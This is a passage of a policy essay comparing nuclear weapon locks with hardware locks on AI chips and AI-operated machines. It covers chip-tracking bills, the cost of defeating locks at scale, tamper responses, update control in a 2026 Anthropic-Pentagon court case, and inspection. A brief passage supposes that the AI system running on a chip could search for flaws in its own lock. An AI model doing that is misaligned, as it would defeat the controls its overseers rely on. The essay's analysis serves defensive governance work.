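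In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

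Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support on December 3.

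Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress had not passed the final bill by early December. The best-known of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

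The Chip Security Act is closer to tracking nuclear material than to use control. A chip that met the Act's requirements could alert the US government if it left an approved country, but would still run any program its owner chose.

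## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI hardware?

A military usually wants the locks on its nuclear weapons to work, because they keep out thieves and disobedient troops. The owner of an AI chip, by contrast, may want to do what the chip's enforcement hardware forbids. Several nuclear lessons still apply, but chip designers have to use them to secure the hardware against its owner.

### How alike are the devices?

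Which nuclear lessons carry over depends partly on the hardware. An AI chip only computes, while a drone, robot or DNA synthesis machine operated by an AI system acts directly on the physical world.

| | Nuclear weapon | AI chip in a data centre | Machine that AI operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Thousands in the largest arsenals | 100,000 or more in a single large data centre | From a few specialized machines to huge fleets |
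| Guards | Armed forces that can retake it | The owner's own staff | Often none |
| Owner's incentives | Mostly favour the lock | May favour evading it | Mixed, because owners also want to avoid accidents |
| Use | Almost never | Continuous | Often daily |
| Replacement | Slow, at special factories | Every few years | Often easy, with ordinary parts |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Possible failure of deterrence | Usually lost computing time | Possible injury if the machine stops at a bad moment |
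| Updates | New codes, but few other changes | Frequent | Frequent |
| Likely attacker | Thief, rogue crew or host country | The owner, sometimes with a state laboratory | The owner, a hacker or the AI system itself |

The best argument for the analogy is that production is concentrated in both cases. One government built every weapon that Kennedy ordered locks for, and Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories making advanced chips in 2023. Governments that controlled those factories could have a lock installed in every new chip before it reached its owner.

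Chips are also much easier to test than weapons. A red team can buy them, ruin hundreds of them and publish what it finds. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 300 ruined chips would cost $9 million, which a large manufacturer could easily afford. A chip's lock doesn't have to be perfect, because a few unlocked chips are far less dangerous than one unlocked bomb.

The main argument against the analogy is that a chip's owner may be the one trying to break its lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. People who take such risks to get chips would probably also pay to unlock them. The closest nuclear precedents are therefore the Soviet missiles in Ukraine and the American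 bombs that Turkey could seize, where the possible attacker is a state with its own engineers and plenty of time. The evidence that nuclear locks would hold is weakest in those cases.

Better algorithms also weaken any lock on computing power. A bomb always needs nuclear material, but each year developers need fewer or cheaper chips to train a model of a given ability. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers linked across continents by ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, so locks on the best chips could still restrict the biggest training runs for some time.

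Ansari sorts likely attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid license fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in the chip's software. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically. States could do this best, but their more dangerous option is to sabotage the chip's design or manufacture, which would put the same hidden weakness in a whole production run. The AI system running on the chip could also be an attacker, a threat with no nuclear counterpart because a warhead can't search for flaws in its own lock.

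### The cost of an attack per device

An attacker pays once to develop a method and then pays something for each device. Suppose that the method costs $10 million to develop and $100 per device to use. For *n* devices, the cost per device is:

$10,000,000 / *n* + $100

A thief with one nuclear weapon pays about $10 million to unlock it, while someone with 100,000 chips pays $200 per chip, less than 1% of the assumed price of a chip. A lock strong enough for a bomb could therefore be much too weak for a chip, even if both locks are equally hard to break the first time.

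Secrets specific to each device can change this. Suppose that every chip contains a different secret key, and that an attacker needs $20,000 worth of laboratory work to extract each one:

| Devices | Cost per device with a shared weakness | Cost per device with separate secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000,100 | $10,020,000 |
| 50 | $200,100 | $220,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,100 | $30,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $20,100 |

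Separate secrets make little difference for one device, but they raise the attacker's total cost for 100,000 chips from $20 million to about $2 billion. They also slow the attacker. If each extraction takes two days, a laboratory that can work on 50 chips at once would need about 11 years to extract all 100,000 secrets.

This protection fails if the attacker can get all the secrets in one place. Nvidia puts a key into each H100 during manufacture. If a manufacturer kept a list of such keys, and stealing it cost $50 million, an attacker with the list could unlock 100,000 chips for $600 each. At about 2,000 chips, theft becomes cheaper than laboratory work under these figures. This is one reason Ansari worries more about the supply chain than about laboratories.

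A chip could instead derive its secret from tiny variations in its own manufacture, so no list would need to exist. Ansari mentions this technique, called a physical unclonable function, as a possible way to identify chips, but notes that its security and feasibility need more research. The technique would not help against someone who can bypass the check without a key, and a flaw in the logic that every chip shares would bring the cost back down to $200.

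In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) say the system must stop attacks that need no physical intrusion, because attackers can repeat them on a large scale. For attacks that involve opening the device, they ask for either evidence of tampering or a response that disables the chip. Designers of nuclear locks had less reason to make this distinction, since an attack that worked on even one weapon would have been a disaster.

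### A lock with no guards behind it

The delay rule compares how long a lock holds with how soon forces can recover the device, so it assumes that someone will try to recover it. Guards can retake a stolen bomb, but if a company starts tampering with its own chips, anyone is unlikely to storm its data centre, and doing so in a foreign country could start a war. Without any response, the company has unlimited time to defeat the lock, so no finite delay is long enough.

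A penalty can partly replace the guards. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and governments need another 30 days to cut off the owner's supply of new chips and security updates. Even if the owner starts tampering just after a visit, a lock that holds for more than 120 days lets the penalty begin before the owner gains anything. But the penalty deters only an owner who needs future supplies more than unrestricted use of the chips it already has, and it would weaken if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

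A lock might also outlast the chip's usefulness. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate that new chips push old ones out of frontier development within about four years. A lock that held that long could do most of its job without guards, whereas a captured bomb would still be dangerous after four years. An old chip does not become harmless, though, because better algorithms may let it run models that only the leading laboratories could run when it was new. A lock that lasts four years is therefore better suited to limiting the largest training runs than to banning a dangerous use that needs only a few chips.

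### Should a civilian chip destroy itself?

Some nuclear weapons destroy critical parts of themselves when sensors detect interference. If AI chips did the same, an attacker would lose the chip even if the attack failed, but the mechanism would also create new ways to lose good hardware.

If the sensors wrongly ruined one chip in 1,000 each year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 100, or about two a week. At $30,000 each, that is $3 million a year for a fleet worth $3 billion. Most owners could probably accept that loss if their systems kept running when a chip failed, and Petrie and Aarne suggest designing for partial failure.

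Sabotage could cost far more because it might affect every chip at once. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone triggers the response across the whole fleet, the expected loss is $30 million a year, ten times the cost of the random false alarms. The owner would lose nothing in most years and $3 billion in a year when it happened. The response could also misfire across the fleet without an attack, for example if a production run contained sensors that reacted to an ordinary power fluctuation.

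FlexHEG's separate tamper circuit would stop a remote hacker if the separation worked, but it would not stop a disloyal technician inside the data centre or a saboteur in the factory. An army can limit these risks with vetted crews and guarded storage sites, but few civilian owners would want to run a data centre that way.

A chip could respond less drastically by erasing its keys and waiting for the manufacturer to install new ones. It could also slow down instead of stopping. Owners could then recover from a mistake, but attackers would have more chances because they could try to imitate the recovery procedure.

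Self-destruction is easiest to justify for data-centre chips under an agreement that limits future training runs, because evidence of tampering alone is not enough there. The owners would also know the risk in advance and could keep spare chips. For chips that hospitals or banks depend on, the danger of sabotage probably outweighs the benefit, and tamper evidence and a reversible shutdown would be better.

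### Machines that AI operates

A nuclear weapon is safe when it is inoperable, so safety engineers design its weak links to fail early and disable it. The same principle often works for a DNA synthesis machine, because if it blocks a dangerous order or shuts down, the main loss is usually the customer's time. But a drone that shuts down in flight may fall on someone, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Such machines need a safe way to finish, such as landing or handing control to a person, and the lock must leave enough of the machine working to do it.

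How strong a lock must be also depends on how many machines an attacker needs. Random inspections suit a limit on large training runs, which need many chips, but a single unlocked DNA synthesis machine might be enough to make something dangerous. Locks on DNA synthesis machines should therefore be closer to the nuclear standard, with strong protection for each device.

Designers should also put the check as close as possible to the part that performs the action. If the check is on the AI chip that steers a robot, the owner can replace the chip with an unlocked one. A check inside the motor controller would still apply after that swap. It could test simple physical facts such as speed or position, much as a warhead's sensors register acceleration, but it could not determine the purpose of the movement.

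The manufacturing argument is weaker for machines than for chips. Many companies make motors, cameras and small processors, and a hobbyist can build a drone from them. Mandatory locks could restrain the large fleets that established manufacturers build, where one hacker might otherwise take over thousands of machines, but they could not stop someone who wants only a few drones.

### Updates and the supplier's power

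Nuclear locks need new codes, but their basic rule stays the same for decades. AI enforcement hardware would need new rules as models and training methods change, and it would need fixes for security flaws. Whoever controls those updates could also change what the hardware allows. A 2026 legal dispute showed how seriously a powerful customer can take that possibility.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, barred its government customers from using it for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on September 25, according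 to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The department's case relied partly on Anthropic's continuing control over its product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a Pentagon memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael on the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

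Anthropic also told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority did not think this settled the matter. They wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but under their reading of the law, the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

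The decision was 2–1. Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not restrictions that a contractor enforces openly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set contract terms.

A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case about a designation under a different law. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and considered the designation unlawful retaliation. The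 appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that narrower law.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argued on November 20 that the full court would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The September ruling still stood then.

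The two rulings together help show how a customer may see a supplier that can change a product after the sale, but they are poor evidence that Anthropic was a danger to the Pentagon. The dispute concerned software and contract terms, and the judges gave the military considerable deference on national security, so it is still unclear how courts would treat a lock in a chip. But a chip that stops working without a fresh license would give its supplier more direct power than Anthropic said it had over Claude. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could plausibly call such a chip a supply-chain risk too.

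Foreign buyers have even more reason to worry. Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks would contain a kill switch, and a government that buys American chips could now cite an American court decision to support the same fear. The Pentagon could also turn to other AI companies, but a country with 100,000 installed chips can't quickly replace them.

Requiring several parties to approve each update would reduce the supplier's power. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the hardware accepts an update only if enough members of a pre-arranged group authorize it, and different kinds of update can need different approvals. If the buyer belongs to that group and has a veto, the supplier can't secretly change the rules, but the buyer could also block a repair that closes a loophole. A compromise would be to let the supplier fix security flaws on its own and require the buyer's consent for new restrictions,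 but someone would still have to check that the security fixes didn't add restrictions or make other changes.

Freezing the hardware would remove the supplier's influence but leave every flaw in place. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into the circuits becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### Burying the lock while keeping it open to inspection

Nuclear engineers learned to place their locks deep inside the weapon, and the lesson applies directly to AI chips. Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor on the main chip to be harder to bypass than a separate part, because signals that never leave the chip are harder to alter. Building the guarantee processor into the main chip would also make it harder for someone to divert chips from the factory before that processor is added.

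A deeply buried lock is harder to inspect, which matters more for chips than for an arsenal because rival states would have to trust the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor in its own section of the chip and publishing that section's design. Auditors could then examine the lock without seeing the rest of the manufacturer's technology. They would still have to cut open some finished chips to check that the factory had followed the published design.

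### Independent barriers

Thousands of small locks spread across a chip make physical attack harder, because an attacker who disables one still has to deal with the others. But if the locks all share one design, they also share its logical flaws, and the number of copies adds no protection against those flaws. A single guarantee processor in a strong enclosure is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Both designs therefore need another barrier that doesn't share their weaknesses.

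Outside inspection could provide a second barrier. Suppose an owner has a 10% chance of defeating the chip's lock and a 5% chance of hiding this from inspectors. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 0.5%. If the inspectors only read signed reports from the same chips, one stolen key could defeat both barriers, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

Inspectors can also use evidence that doesn't come from the chips, such as electricity use. Ansari considers this a practical way to detect large computing clusters, although it can't show whether a cluster is training AI or doing other heavy work such as climate modelling. A power meter and a chip's lock, like the two strong links in a warhead, are useful together because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

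### Checking that the lock is on

The story of the eight zeros applies almost directly to chips. A manufacturer could ship every chip with a license that never expires, or leave a maintenance mode open because customers complained about delays. The chips would still pass a test that checks whether they refuse an invalid license. Inspectors should instead try to run a forbidden job on ordinary chips in an ordinary data centre, using the owner's actual settings.

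Chips are easier to check than missiles because they can send signed reports of their settings every day, so no inspector has to travel to a silo. But the reports cover only the chips that send them, so a regulator also needs a register of all existing chips. Otherwise, an owner could show the regulator the locked chips and use others. Ansari thinks registers are achievable fairly soon, partly because so few factories make advanced chips.

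### A reason to accept the lock

American officers accepted nuclear locks partly because the locks let them disperse their weapons. Chip owners will probably want a comparable benefit. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers who would normally tolerate only 1–2% in extra cost ($100–200 million on a $10 billion data centre) might accept 5% ($500 million) if they needed the system to satisfy regulations, and 20% ($2 billion) with top-level support. These guesses suggest that a legal requirement or a political bargain could get developers to pay for a much stronger lock than they would out of goodwill.

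Gomes proposes a bargain close to the nuclear one, in which governments would let developers distribute AI models widely and hardware would verify how people used them. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. That figure includes unconfirmed suspicions, and secretly using a chatbot is far easier than unlocking a chip, but the survey suggests that a ban often fails when people find what it forbids useful.

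The bargain would be risky while many older chips had no locks. Kennedy could hold back weapons until there were plans to fit locks to them, and he could recover a weapon if an ally broke the terms. But once developers have published a model, anyone can copy it to an unlocked chip, and nobody can take it back. A cautious government would therefore let developers release the most capable models only after locked chips had replaced most of the older ones that could run them.
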